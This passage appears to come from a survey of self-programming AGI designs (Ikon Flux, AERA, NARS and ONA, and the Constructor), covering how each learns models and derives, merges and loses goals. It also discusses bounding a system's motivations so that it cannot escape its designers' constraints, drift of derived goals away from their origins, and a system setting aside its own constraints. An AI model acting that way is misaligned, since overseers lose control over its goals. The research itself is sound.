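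The system cannot rewrite all of its code. Device drivers and low-level processing of sound and video run on separate machines, behind interfaces that hide their code from the rewriting programs. These external functions are also the only ones that affect the outside world. An Ikon Flux rover could learn from experience that its camera had developed a fault, but it could not rewrite the camera's driver.

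### From an unexplained sound to a new program

Nivel and Thórisson want such a system to capture, among other things, a sound with a distinct pitch and no known cause. In a hypothetical example of how one cycle might proceed from there, engineers have given a rover a drive to keep its camera lens clear and an external function that closes the lens cover.

The microphone picks up a whistle, and the interface turns it into an object in memory. A program in the bootstrap segment matches strong inputs that no model predicted, and the whistle is one, so the program writes a smaller program to detect that pitch. Over the next few days the smaller program detects three more whistles, and each time dust covers the lens about twenty seconds later. Another bootstrap program, which looks for recurring sequences, then writes a model in which a whistle leads to dust after twenty seconds.

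At the next whistle, the model predicts dust, which conflicts with the drive. A planning program works backward from the drive and writes a new goal, to close the cover within twenty seconds. It then writes a program that closes the cover whenever that whistle occurs. From then on, the rover reacts without repeating the reasoning. Nivel and Thórisson compare this kind of shortcut to Pavlov's dog, which learned to salivate at the bell that preceded its meat.

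If the lens stays clean, other programs raise the new program's activation and resilience. If the whistle turns out to come from a loose panel and dust rarely follows it, these values fall, and the program eventually expires.

The rover has written a model, a goal and two programs that no engineer foresaw. The goal is still derived, because it serves the drive to keep the lens clear. Most of the difficulty lies in the program that notices the sequence, since a real system would have to pick out the whistle and the dust from a vast number of other objects. Nivel and Thórisson had written programs to find larger patterns of organization in the system's activity, but they say that doing this in a general, deterministic way remained unsolved.

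### Loki at the theater

In 2005 a system called Loki, built on Ikon Flux, controlled the stage machinery for a play, *Roma Amor*, at the Cité des Sciences et de l'Industrie in Paris. It consisted of about 300,000 objects on average. Loki took part in rehearsals, adjusting its reactions under the director's guidance, and ran unsupervised during the shows. It operated for twenty days in total while the actors varied their behavior and the company altered the script.

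Loki is good evidence that software of this design can run reliably in real time, but much weaker evidence about self-programming. The production left no money or time for a formal evaluation, so nobody measured how much of Loki's behavior on stage came from programs it had written and how much came from the bootstrap segment. Nivel and Thórisson also report that they kept a significant part of that segment, including the drives, from evolving, so Loki could not rebuild its own motivations, which their definition of structural autonomy requires.

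### AERA and its language

Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues made this restriction a principle in the successor to Ikon Flux, AERA (the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), which they present in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013). AERA is autocatalytic because its components produce one another, endogenous because its behavior results only from its own operation and goals, and reflective because it can analyze and rewrite its own structure. An outsider can instruct it only indirectly, and it evaluates the instruction in light of what it already knows. But Nivel and colleagues exclude the management of motivations from rewriting, so that the system cannot escape its designers' constraints, and they call the result bounded autonomy.

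AERA runs on a language called Replicode, which Nivel and Thórisson describe in *Towards a Programming Paradigm for Control Systems*. Almost all knowledge in Replicode takes the form of small models, each of which treats a left-hand pattern as leading to a right-hand one. An example could be "boarding bus 19 leads to arriving at the university."

Engineers often distinguish forward models, which predict what will happen, from inverse models, which prescribe what to do, as Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) do in their project report, *Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture*. In Replicode, one model serves as both. If the system boards bus 19, the model predicts that it will arrive at the university. If the system has the goal of reaching the university, the same model produces the goal of boarding bus 19. Thousands of models can link together this way, with predictions passing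 up from the sensors and goals passing down from the drives to motor commands.

Nivel and Thórisson had a practical reason for using the same models for prediction and prescription. A system can check a prediction by waiting to see what happens. A failed plan is harder to interpret, because the system may have had sound knowledge but chosen badly among several possible subgoals. If prescriptions had separate models, the system would have no reliable way to correct them.

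### How AERA learns and discards models

AERA learns when a prediction fails or when it reaches a goal without having predicted that it would. A program then searches recent inputs for an explanation. It sets aside the inputs that existing models explain and pairs each remaining one with the surprising event, and each pair becomes a candidate model. The program follows the rule that earlier events cause later ones. This rule produces many false models, as Nivel and Thórisson admit, so the system depends on removing them quickly.

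It does so by keeping score. Nivel and colleagues define a model's reliability as

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

A model whose only prediction was correct has a reliability of 1/2. One that has been right 90 times out of 100 has a reliability of about 0.89. A new model therefore begins with little influence and gains more only by predicting well. If its reliability falls below a threshold, the system stops acting on its predictions but keeps checking them, so its reliability can recover. The system deletes the model if its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold.

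A model can also be right in some cases and wrong in others. In the 2013 report's example, the system is learning which bus goes to Reykjavik University, and it starts with a model that accepts any color, number and license plate. It finds that two yellow number 19 buses with different plates go there, but a yellow 14 and a yellow 15 do not. The system writes conditions that record these cases, then writes broader ones by putting variables in place of the details that differ between cases. One broader condition, "yellow, number 19, any plate", competes with the narrower ones, and conditions that predict poorly or go unused eventually disappear.

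With this method, an AERA system that has only watched may hold many models that predict reliably but are useless for planning. For example, a system that watched a farmyard might learn that a rooster's crowing leads to sunrise. That model predicts well every morning, so nothing would remove it. The prediction would fail only if the system acted on it by making the rooster crow at midnight.

### Attention and deadlines

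Every time a model could process an input, AERA creates a job, and it usually has more jobs than it can finish. It runs those with the highest priority and may delay or drop the rest. Each input has a time limit, from which the system calculates its urgency:

urgency = 1 − time left / (longest time left for any input + U)

U is a small positive number that prevents the least urgent input from scoring exactly zero. Suppose a kitchen robot has to lift a pan off the stove within 2 seconds and set the table within 18. If U is 2, the pan's urgency is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9, and the table's is 0.1. (As printed, the formula gives an input whose deadline has passed an urgency of 1, although the accompanying explanation says that an expired goal drops to zero.)

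AERA multiplies urgency by likelihood, which is the product of the reliabilities of all the models involved. A chain of three models, each with a reliability of 0.9, has a likelihood of 0.73, so long chains of reasoning tend to get lower priority than short ones. A job's priority also depends on how useful its model is at that moment. For a job that makes a prediction, that usefulness depends on the most valuable unachieved goal the model has produced. AERA attends to whatever its highest-priority jobs are processing, so it has no separate module for attention.

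The system simulates its options before acting. In Replicode, it spends half of a fixed period deriving possible subgoals and the other half predicting their consequences, then commits to the best. If two goals conflict, it keeps the one with the higher expected value. When it has little time, it can shorten this period, which makes it faster but more likely to choose familiar solutions.

### What the seed fixes

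The hand-written seed gives an AERA system its drives, a few actions and some starting models. A drive may be something no sensor can detect, such as "keep operating successfully", so the seed also includes top-level models that link the drive to observable signs, such as a reward from the system's owner. The system cannot rewrite the executive, which lies beneath the seed. The executive contains the procedures for matching patterns, monitoring predictions and extracting new models, as well as the templates for the models' equations, which are all linear.

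AERA composes new programs freely, but its method for making them is largely fixed. Although it can adjust some settings of its learning process, such as the thresholds for discarding models, it cannot invent a different rule for finding causes.

Although the system's drives are described as fixed, Nivel and Thórisson allow it to deactivate the least essential ones when resources run dangerously low, if it has been given or has acquired the knowledge to do so. Since drives can also encode constraints, the system might stop attending to a constraint without ever rewriting it.

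### Learning to conduct an interview

The main test of AERA was whether an agent, S1, could learn to conduct an interview by watching people. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues reported the results in *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language* (2014), and the 2013 report gives further details. Two people talked by video link, each seeing the other as an animated figure across a table with objects on it. Motion sensors tracked their heads and arms, and software recognized their words and the timing and pitch of their speech. S1 received this data in real time. Once it could predict the main events accurately, it took the place of one person and talked to the other.

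S1's seed contained commands (such as moving a hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing), some models of what these commands do, and a few goals, but no grammar. One goal was to please the interviewer, which the team defined as getting a "thank you" or a new question.

In one experiment, the interviewer told the interviewee to move colored cubes and spheres around. In the other, they discussed how to recycle objects such as a glass bottle and an aluminum can.

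| | Moving objects | Discussing recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Language | A dozen or so words in fixed fragments | 100 words in many sentence forms |
| Time S1 spent watching | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Length of recorded test | About 10 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Errors found | 0 | 0 |

S1 learned to play both roles. While watching people move objects, S1 learned that it could get a cube moved by asking someone to move it, that "there" goes with a pointing gesture, and that "it" refers to the object at the center of attention. In the recycling interviews, it learned to put words in the right order and to answer questions appropriately. A statistical search for recurring sequences found similar timing whether or not S1 took part. The patterns between two people were somewhat more complex, though, and S1 took turns slightly more slowly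 than people did.

S1's most impressive behavior was interrupting to meet a time limit. It had seen an interviewer interrupt near the end of an interview that was about to overrun. When S1 was the interviewer, the person it was interviewing deliberately took too long over the first questions, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 predicted that the interview would miss its deadline, so it interrupted. If it had only memorized when interruptions occur, it would have waited until the end. The project's website, OpenAERA, has a video of S1 interrupting in this way.

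The perfect scores need more caution because S1 learned by watching two of its developers, and one of them then tested it. Nivel and colleagues argue that its skills should carry over to other people because the developers were not actors and had no script, but they did not test it with strangers. The test also lasted only fifteen minutes, or about a hundred turns at the pace of the interviews S1 had watched. A system that made mistakes in 3 percent of its turns would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making none in a test that short.

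S1 also had some help learning language. Its designers did not give it a vocabulary, but they limited the speech recognizer's output to 100 words because the recognizer made so many mistakes. The people's questions and answers were always correct and consistent, and Nivel and colleagues expected that learning from incorrect language would have taken much more than 20 hours. S1 could say how long a glass bottle takes to disintegrate, but the experiment did not show whether it could use that fact for anything except answering a question about bottles.

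S1 also had no way to satisfy its curiosity. It learned only when something unexpected happened, and it had difficulty with causes it could not observe directly. The designers had tried letting a prototype learn through exploratory movements, but they had to write the goals for these by hand, so they left the technique out of S1. AERA also has functions for modeling and controlling its own operation, but S1 did not use them. The experiments therefore test how well a system can write its own models under fixed goals, but they do not test structural autonomy.

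A later paper, *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning* (Thórisson, 2020), proposes that a system of this kind could learn about any phenomenon if its seed refers to things it can observe from the start and anything new shares at least one observable or inferred feature with what it already knows. *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation* (Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson, 2024) covers planning and systems that explain themselves. AERA results from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and the interviews remain the fullest demonstration of what the architecture can learn.

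### The argument against hand-coding

All this work rests on the belief that the usual way of building AI cannot lead to general intelligence, as Thórisson (2009) argues in *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* He calls the usual approach constructionist because developers build each part by hand, like construction workers. In the constructivist approach, developers write a small initial part and the system constructs the rest.

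He starts from the habit of dividing intelligence into problems small enough for a student or a small team. This works only if someone can later combine the solutions, and he thinks the mind has too many interdependent parts for that. Similarly, studying one lake and three of its animal species would not explain an ecosystem. Attention, learning and analogy have to operate across the whole mind, so no team can build them separately and add them at the end.

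Thórisson had built large systems by hand himself. One let Honda's ASIMO robot play board games with children, and another, an artificial radio host, learned to avoid interrupting people. Some of his systems had more than eighty modules, and in the two he describes, removing any module broke the whole system. He had also helped develop a method for making such systems easier to extend. After using it for ten years, he judged that it improved on standard methods linearly at best, while the problems from unexpected interactions between modules grew exponentially. From this he concludes that a generally intelligent system must generate its own code and organize its own growth. He also argues that its components should be small and transparent, because a system can rewrite only what it can understand.

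This evidence is persuasive about hand-built systems but gives weaker support for the alternative. Thórisson acknowledges that readers may doubt whether two examples represent the whole field, and he presents his central claim, that general intelligence is too complex for any extension of traditional methods, as an operating assumption. Even if he is right, a system would not necessarily have to rewrite its own architecture, because people could write a fairly simple learning system by hand and let it acquire everything else from data.

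Large language models are built in roughly this way, and they have made his argument easier to test. The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark is a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public with no special training solved each task. Chollet and colleagues (May 2025) reported in "ARC-AGI-2" that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent. Later models have scored much higher.

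These results support Thórisson's view that developers should not try to write a system's knowledge by hand, but they count against his account of what should replace it. People design a language model's architecture, and training fills it with billions of numbers whose meaning is largely obscure even to experts. This is nearly the opposite of the small, transparent components he proposes. Thórisson could reply that puzzles are a narrow test, and that a model whose numbers stay fixed after training does not keep learning while it works, as his rover would. That would be a fair defense of lifelong learning as a goal, but it would not show that his method is the only way to reach general abilities.

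His standard of scaling also applies to AERA. When the vocabulary grew from a dozen words to a hundred, with longer sentences and more gestures, the time S1 had to spend watching rose from two and a half minutes to twenty hours, a factor of 480. Nivel and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of ways the words could combine. They did not report a third experiment with a thousand words.

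## The view that goals grow out of reasoning: NARS

AERA's learning cannot change its original goals, but NARS, the reasoning system that Pei Wang has developed since the 1990s, does not protect original goals in this way. Once someone has entered a goal, NARS divides its attention between that goal and the goals it derives from it, and the derived goals can end up with more. Nivel and colleagues nevertheless regarded NARS as the closest earlier work to their own in aims and assumptions, although they thought its design might be too complicated both for learning and for using what it learns.

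NARS stands for Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. Researchers have built several versions. The two relevant here are OpenNARS, which is mainly a research platform, and OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a leaner program for practical uses such as robotics.

### Too little knowledge and too little time

Wang, Li and Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, define intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has fixed memory and processing power. Problems can arrive at any moment and have any content, as long as they are in a format the system can read. A late solution may be worth less than an early one.

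Wang argues that a system with enough knowledge and resources would not need intelligence, because it could follow a ready-made procedure or search through every option. By this argument, a route planner with a complete map and unlimited time would show no intelligence, no matter how good its routes were.

The premise explains the "non-axiomatic" in the name. An axiom is a statement that a reasoner never gives up, and a system that may always learn something new can't treat any statement about the world that way. The premise also changes what counts as success. *A General Theory of Intelligence* proposes to judge behavior by whether it was reasonable given the knowledge and time the system had, not by whether it was correct. This standard is fair to a system that has to act on little information, but it makes failures harder to count against the design, since one can blame almost any mistake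 on inexperience.

### Statements, evidence and programs

NARS expresses all its beliefs and goals in a formal language called Narsese. A simple statement links two terms, as in "robin → bird", which means that a robin is a kind of bird. The symbol "⇒" means "if-then" and links whole statements. An event is a statement whose truth depends on the time, such as "the robot is at the dock". An operation is an event, such as driving down a corridor, that the system can bring about by running code. Goals are statements too, so NARS can reason about them with the same rules it uses for the other kinds of statement.

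Each belief has a truth-value made up of two numbers. Wang and his co-authors define them by the amount of evidence, where w⁺ is the positive evidence, w is all the evidence, and k is a constant, normally 1:

frequency f = w⁺ / w

confidence c = w / (w + k)

Suppose a household robot has visited its charging dock nine times and charged on eight of those visits. Its belief "at the dock ⇒ battery charged" has a frequency of 0.89 and a confidence of 0.9. If the robot had visited once and charged, the frequency would be 1.0 but the confidence only 0.5. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can change any belief, including those that designers put in.

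According to Wang, NARS can combine operations into larger ones by putting them in sequence, running them in parallel, making one depend on a condition, or repeating them, so a group of statements can serve as a program. For example, "If the battery is low, drive down the corridor, turn, and back up until the contacts touch" would be a single compound operation. The system can then run it without much reasoning between the steps. *NARS as an AGI*, a set of lecture notes, compares the result to logic programming, with Narsese as the programming language and the reasoning engine as its interpreter.

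This is self-programming at the first of the three levels that Wang and his fellow editors distinguished. NARS also gets new basic operations when a user, or the system itself, connects a device while NARS is running. It then has to learn what each operation is good for, but it has not invented the operation the way the office robot invented "push".

### From a goal to an action

According to *Goal Generation and Management in NARS* (Hahm, Xu and Wang, 2021), every new copy of the system starts without goals and receives its original goals while it runs. It has no general way to refuse a goal that arrives in a readable format, although it may give the goal so little attention that it has no effect. NARS therefore does not meet Castelfranchi's condition that an autonomous agent adopts another's goal only if doing so serves a goal of its own.

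Suppose the robot's owner enters the goal "battery charged" with a desire-value of (1.0, 0.9). A desire-value is the truth-value of the statement that an event leads to the system's overall desired state. The 1.0 means that all the evidence favors wanting a charged battery, and the 0.9 reflects how much evidence there is. NARS therefore treats wanting as a kind of believing, which lets it apply its ordinary rules to goals.

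The robot also believes "at the dock ⇒ battery charged", with a truth-value of (0.9, 0.9). Backward inference turns this into a new goal, "at the dock". To calculate its desire-value, Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, uses the standard NARS formula for deduction:

f = f₁ × f₂

c = f₁ × f₂ × c₁ × c₂

The new goal has a frequency of 0.9 × 1.0, or 0.9, and a confidence of 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. Xu notes that the main book on the system's logic does not specify a formula for goals. Some earlier work multiplied only the two confidences, which would give 0.81. Under Xu's formula, an unreliable means gets a lower confidence as well as a lower frequency.

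NARS may derive a goal from a belief that is little more than a guess. In one OpenNARS run that Wang and colleagues describe, the system learned that Michael had sold a car and then that he was rich. From this single case it inferred, with a confidence of 0.31, that selling a car makes one rich. When given the goal of being rich, it derived the goal of selling a car, with a confidence of 0.28.

A derived goal does not lead straight to action, because it may conflict with other goals. NARS first merges it with whatever desire it already has for the same event. The rule for this, called revision, pools the evidence. A confidence of c corresponds to an amount of evidence w = k × c / (1 − c), so the merged values are:

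f = (w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

c = (w₁ + w₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + k)

Suppose the owner has also told the robot to stay out of the way, and the robot believes that it is out of the way when it is at the dock. If the numbers are the same as before, this gives "at the dock" a second desire-value of (0.9, 0.73). Each desire-value corresponds to 2.7 units of evidence. Combining them gives 5.4 units, which leaves the frequency at 0.9 and raises the confidence to 0.84.

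The goal must then compete for processing. In *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0*, Wang, Hammer and colleagues (2020) give each task a priority, which is roughly its share of the system's attention, and a durability, which controls how fast that share shrinks. If a task has a priority of 0.8 and a durability of 0.5, its priority falls to 0.4 after a set period and to 0.2 after another. The system picks its next task by chance, with better odds for higher priorities, because low-priority tasks might never be processed if it always took the top one. A task loses priority as the system achieves it and gains priority each time it turns up again. A goal that many lines of reasoning lead to can therefore receive more attention than the original goal it came from.

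When NARS considers a goal, it reduces the desire-value to a single number, the expectation:

expectation = c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5

With no evidence, the expectation is 0.5. For "at the dock" it is 0.79 with one source of support and 0.84 with both. NARS actively pursues a goal only if the goal's expectation exceeds a threshold, which the designers set to make the system more or less cautious. The threshold in this example is 0.75. Hahm and colleagues note that a goal usually needs support from many derivations to exceed the threshold.

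Once a goal passes the threshold, NARS checks whether the desired event is already happening. If it is, the system does nothing. Otherwise, if the goal is an operation, the system executes it. If the goal is not an operation, the system looks for beliefs about how to bring the event about and derives further goals from them. The robot is almost certain, with a truth-value of (1.0, 0.99), that driving down the corridor will take it to the dock. Driving down the corridor therefore becomes a goal with an expectation of 0.80, which exceeds the threshold, so the robot sets off.

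### When the dock stops working

Now the charging contacts break. The robot's belief in the dock had a confidence of 0.9, which corresponds to nine units of evidence. If each failed visit counts as one unit against the belief, nine failures cut its frequency from 0.9 to 0.45. If the robot now used the corrected belief to derive "at the dock" from "battery charged" for the first time, the expectation would be only 0.48.

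But it derived that goal long ago, and NARS does not tie the goal to the belief that produced it. The new, weaker derivation would not necessarily cancel the old one either. Wang and colleagues explain that NARS pools two judgments only if they rest on separate evidence, and these two share the first nine visits. When the evidence overlaps, the system chooses the judgment with more positive and less negative evidence. If it treats desires the same way as beliefs, it will choose the outdated one. The old desire may eventually fade, but the robot still has its other reason to be at the dock, which is to stay out of the way.

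One evening the owner carries the robot to a socket in the kitchen, where it charges. The robot now has one piece of evidence for a better way to reach its original goal:

| Goal | Desire-value | Expectation | Expectation of driving there |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the dock, for both reasons | (0.9, 0.84) | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| At the dock, only to stay out of the way | (0.9, 0.73) | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| At the kitchen socket, to charge | (1.0, 0.45) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

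With a threshold of 0.75, the robot drives to the dock instead of the socket, even if it no longer wants to charge at the dock. It parks at the dead dock while its battery runs down. The desire to be at the dock, which it first formed in order to charge, now keeps it from charging.

In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang calls this goal alienation. It begins when a motive becomes independent of the one it came from, which the psychologist Gordon Allport called functional autonomy in 1937. The link between the two goals becomes merely historical, and the derived goal may prevent the original from being achieved.

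Wang gives several reasons for letting this happen. A system with limited resources can't remember where every goal came from and check each one whenever it acts. A derived goal may also still be useful when its parent is inactive, because other goals may need it or the parent may become active again. For example, a robot that still goes to the broken dock will find out if someone repairs it.

He also values goal alienation, which he holds "responsible for the autonomy, initiative, and originality of intelligent systems". He argues that the motives that most distinguish people from other animals are the ones furthest from their biological roots. People probably first made music and played games as means to something else, but now do so for fun. He adds that many of the highest achievers in science, art and business enjoy the work for its own sake. He concludes that banning goal alienation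 would mean banning intelligence.

Under Wang's premise, any system will sometimes pursue a means that defeats its end, because some of its beliefs are wrong. No design can prevent that, but it does not follow that a system should keep pursuing the means after it has discovered the mistake. Wang rejects the alternative of deriving only goals that the system can prove to be consistent with its original ones, which he thinks would leave it no more intelligent than a conventional computer. But a designer could do something in between, such as having the system occasionally recheck the belief behind a derived goal. OpenNARS already keeps a limited record of where its goals came from, according to Hahm and colleagues. Rechecking would take processing time from other tasks, and it would sometimes end a pursuit that had become worthwhile for its own sake. A designer would have to weigh these drawbacks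 against wasted effort like the robot's nine trips.

Functional autonomy explains how a goal can outlive its original purpose, but it doesn't distinguish a vocation in art or science from a useless habit. A person who comes to love music gets something from it, while the robot gets nothing from the broken dock. NARS needs another way to tell such cases apart, and it does this partly by rewarding goals and beliefs associated with satisfaction.

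Hahm and colleagues expect that over a very long life a NARS might acquire entirely new goals and lose its original ones. They suggest that someone enter the original goals again from time to time. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), Wang had already argued against relying on a single supreme goal. He maintains that a generally intelligent system should always have several separately specified goals, some precise and fully achievable, others vague and only partly achievable. He does not think such systems must escape control, because people can influence both their initial goals and their experience.

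### What learning can change

Learning can change anything that NARS can express in Narsese, including its beliefs, concepts, compound operations, desires and picture of itself. The concept "self" begins with the built-in operations, so the system at first represents itself as whatever it can do and feel. Wang and colleagues place no limit on how far this concept may change, and they allow that after a long life the system might be unrecognizable from its earlier self-image.

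NARS also has an underlying layer that experience cannot change, and Wang holds that every system needs such a core. It consists of the grammar of Narsese, the rules of inference, the basic routines for managing memory and attention, and the set of operations the system can use to act on its own mind. The robot can learn that the dock is broken, but it cannot learn a different formula for deduction, even if the current one works badly.

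NARS's mental operations give it some influence over its own thinking. One lets it lower its confidence in a belief it has come to doubt, and another lets it turn its attention to a concept even though no new task calls for it. A third kind lets a belief prompt a goal, as when "it is cold" leads to "close the window". These operations supplement the automatic control routines. In the 2020 design, the system may also adjust some of its settings while running, but not the functions that allocate its attention.

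More radical designs let a system rewrite its own reasoning. Wang and his co-authors reject these designs because they usually rest on the assumption that the system can be sure a change is an improvement and has the resources to work this out. Both conflict with the premise of insufficient knowledge and resources. Unlike AERA, though, NARS lets learning change its original goals.

Even so, the fixed layer contains some built-in preferences. In the OpenNARS 3.1.0 design, the system constantly measures its overall satisfaction, its alertness, how busy it is, and how well its body is working. Wang and colleagues describe these measures as in a sense "innate goals", each with a preferred level, although none overrides the rest. In the 2018 account, the system also gives more attention to ideas associated with satisfaction and less to those associated with dissatisfaction. Even a new NARS with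 no goals in its memory has a tendency to seek pleasure, which its designers built in and it cannot unlearn.

### Tests of goals and skills

Hahm and colleagues illustrate their account of goals with two small simulations. In one, the system starts with one goal, to touch a finish line, and some background knowledge, including that it can jump over obstacles. When an obstacle blocks its path, it derives the goal of jumping, clears the obstacle and continues. In the other, NARS drives a car and has two goals, to drive forward and not to hit pedestrians. These goals conflict only when a pedestrian stands in the road. The system then derives a desire to brake and a desire not to drive, which together stop the car. Both simulations are demonstrations rather than measurements, and people supplied the knowledge the system needed to find the right action.

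ONA has the best results for learning skills. As Hammer and Lofthouse explain in *'OpenNARS for Applications'*, it learns beliefs of the form "in situation a, operation op leads to g". If g is a goal and a has just occurred, the system considers executing op. It compares all such options and carries out the best one if its expectation is high enough. Otherwise, the situations in which a known operation would work become goals themselves. ONA starts with no such beliefs, so at first it executes operations at random, which its designers call motor babbling. Without this babbling, it could never connect its actions with their consequences.

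Hammer and Lofthouse ran ONA for 24 hours on Pong, a video game in which the player moves a bat to hit a ball. It learned in under ten seconds and then hit 156.6 balls for every one it missed, a success rate of 99.4 percent. The older OpenNARS took two minutes to learn and hit 2.5 balls for every miss, a success rate of 71 percent. ONA's test was harder, with a ball about twice as fast and a third operation to learn.

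Two other tests show how ONA finds ways to reach a goal. In the first, it had to plan how to undo a screw without a screwdriver, using only what its designers had told it about various objects. It consistently found the solution, which was to melt a toothbrush and reshape it, within 30 steps of inference. The older program often needed 100,000 or more. The second test also required ONA to generalize from two examples. It watched a user go to two switches and activate them. When it was then given the goal of turning on a third switch, which it had not seen anyone use, it went to that switch and activated it.

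In *Machine Psychology*, the psychologist Robert Johansson (2024) tested ONA with methods psychologists use on animals. In operant conditioning, an animal changes how it behaves because of the consequences, as when a thirsty rat learns to press a lever for water. ONA had two operations, "left" and "right", and started with a 90 percent chance of acting at random. Johansson switched off its reasoning about categories and relations, leaving only its reasoning about events and actions.

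In a typical trial, one symbol appeared on the left and another on the right, and Johansson then entered an arbitrary goal, G. If ONA made the correct choice, G followed. ONA could derive from one such success the belief that choosing left when the first symbol is on the left leads to G. It reached 100 percent accuracy in this task, where guessing would give about 50 percent. In a second task, Johansson reversed the correct answers midway, and ONA adjusted. In the third, the correct choice depended on an additional cue, and ONA's accuracy was again high.

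These experiments are good evidence that ONA can learn from consequences and change its habits when the consequences change, but much weaker evidence about where goals come from. Johansson entered G in every trial, and compares this to depriving a rat of water so that it will work for water. Pong ran for a whole day, but the goal of the game never changed. A derived goal could persist after its parent goal was gone only in a run with several lasting goals that the experimenter left alone.

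ONA's design may also make alienation less likely. When no new input arrives, the priority of everything in its queue decays toward zero, so the system always recovers from a busy period. This makes it steadier but gives a derived goal little time to become independent. So although ONA has the best test results of any version of NARS, it is not the best version for studying alienation, the effect Wang considers most important.

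Some work from 2026 makes NARS easier to use. *DriftScript* (2026) presents a programming language that replaces the symbols of Narsese with English keywords. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) describes a set of reasoning problems in Narsese, limited to those that ONA answered correctly. Neither paper concerns how a system manages its goals, but Xu's work from the same year does.

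### Wanting something not to happen

Xu found that NARS could reason badly about things it was meant to avoid. Researchers usually expressed "avoid being hurt" as the goal "not hurt". Xu imagines a system with a button and a light. It believes that pressing the button is followed by not being hurt with a frequency of 0.9, and that pressing it while the light is on leads to being hurt with a frequency of 0.7. A sensible system would leave the button alone, especially when the light is on. But this system presses it, because pressing looks like a good means to the goal "not hurt", and since 0.9 is greater than 0.7, it may press even when the light is on. It mistakes the usual absence of harm for a result of pressing the button.

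Xu explains that "not hurt" can mean two things. It can be a state to bring about, which gives the system a reason to do anything that precedes that state, or it can mean that hurt is to be avoided, which gives the system a reason not to do whatever causes hurt. Xu introduces a separate "anti-goal" for the second meaning. If pressing leads to hurt, and hurt is an anti-goal, then pressing becomes an anti-goal too.

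Suppose docking is noisy and the household robot believes, with a truth-value of (0.9, 0.9), that being at the dock wakes the baby. An ordinary goal of waking the baby with a frequency of 0 would not affect whether the robot docks, because the deduction formula would give the derived goal a confidence of 0. If waking the baby is instead an anti-goal with a value of (1.0, 0.9), being at the dock becomes an anti-goal with a value of (0.9, 0.73), which is equivalent to a goal with a value of (0.1, 0.73). Merging this with the original desire to dock and charge, at (0.9, 0.73), gives a frequency of 0.5 and an expectation of exactly 0.5, so the robot stays where it is.

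Sometimes avoiding harm requires action. Xu's system concludes that an action prevents a harm only after finding that, under some condition, the harm follows if it does nothing and does not follow if it acts. Whistling to keep tigers away would fail this test, since the tigers stay away in either case.

Xu built a minimal system to check four situations, each with a light, a button, and either food or hurt:

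| What the system learns | What it wants | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing when the light is on leads to food | Food | Presses |
| Pressing when the light is on leads to hurt | To avoid hurt | Does not press |
| The light leads to hurt unless it presses | To avoid hurt | Presses |
| The light leads to food unless it presses | Food | Does not press |

Each run lasted 160 working cycles. The system pressed or refrained at random for the first 80, then acted on the goals it had derived. Xu scored each portion of food as +1 and each hurt as −1. In the second half, the two food runs kept gaining points and the two hurt runs almost stopped losing them. These results confirm that the rules work as intended in four simple cases, but they do not show how the rules would perform among thousands of competing beliefs.

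The last two situations were harder to learn because the system had to detect that an expected event had not happened. Xu compares this with a 2012 experiment by Guitart-Masip and colleagues, in which people learned to act for a reward or hold back to avoid punishment more readily than to act to avoid punishment or hold back for a reward. The match is suggestive, though Xu accepts that the two accounts explain the pattern by very different mechanisms. Xu also supplied the system's motivations in all four runs, and leaves the question of how a system might acquire them to future work.

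## The view that a system should build its own values: the Constructor

Alexei Samsonovich, a researcher at George Mason University, had proposed an answer to Xu's open question in 2009. *The Constructor Metacognitive Architecture* claimed that a human-level learner should deliberately construct its system of values and goals, along with its knowledge, its reasoning processes, and the course of its own cognitive growth. It would use an internal virtual reality to build its learning processes. In NARS, goals drift away from their origins as a side effect of limited time and memory, whereas the Constructor is supposed to change its values on purpose.

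Samsonovich presented the idea at the 2009 AAAI Fall Symposium in Arlington. Thórisson's case against hand-coding and a paper by Wang on insufficient knowledge and resources came from the same meeting (dblp, *AAAI Fall Symposium 2009*, 2009).

The best guide to how a Constructor might work is an earlier design, GMU BICA (George Mason University's "biologically inspired cognitive architecture"), which *An Integrated Self-Aware Cognitive Architecture* (2008) specifies in some detail. Treating its mechanisms as the Constructor's is a reasonable inference because Samsonovich helped design both, both depend on metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), and a related tutoring proposal, Cognitive Constructor, has GMU BICA at its core.

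### Schemas and mental states

GMU BICA stores its knowledge as schemas, which are templates for anything the system can think about or do. The number two and "yield to the car on the right" are both schemas. Each schema is a graph whose nodes refer to other schemas or to hard-coded functions. To use the yielding schema, the system makes a copy, fills the slot for "car" with a van it sees, checks that the conditions hold, and may then carry out the action.

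Some schemas, called learning schemas or meta-schemas, make other schemas. In one of the report's examples, an instructor teaches a robot what "to the right of the pillar" means. The robot turns toward the pillar, memorizes the distance, turns right until the pillar is no longer straight ahead, and finds the spot in front of itself at the remembered distance. The instructor then tells the robot to repeat these steps in its imagination, allow any object in place of the pillar, and store the result. A meta-schema carries out these three instructions. The system can acquire schemas, and a meta-schema is a schema, so the system could presumably acquire new ways of learning. That would take it to the third level of self-programming, which neither AERA nor NARS reaches.

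Each mental state contains copies of schemas and represents one point of view. I-Now holds what the agent currently perceives and thinks, I-Next what it is about to do, and I-Goal what it wants. I-Imagined holds a possibility the agent is simulating, and I-Meta a view of the other states. The agent also uses mental states to simulate other people. States that are no longer active go into episodic memory, the memory of personal experience, and the agent can later retrieve and reinterpret them.

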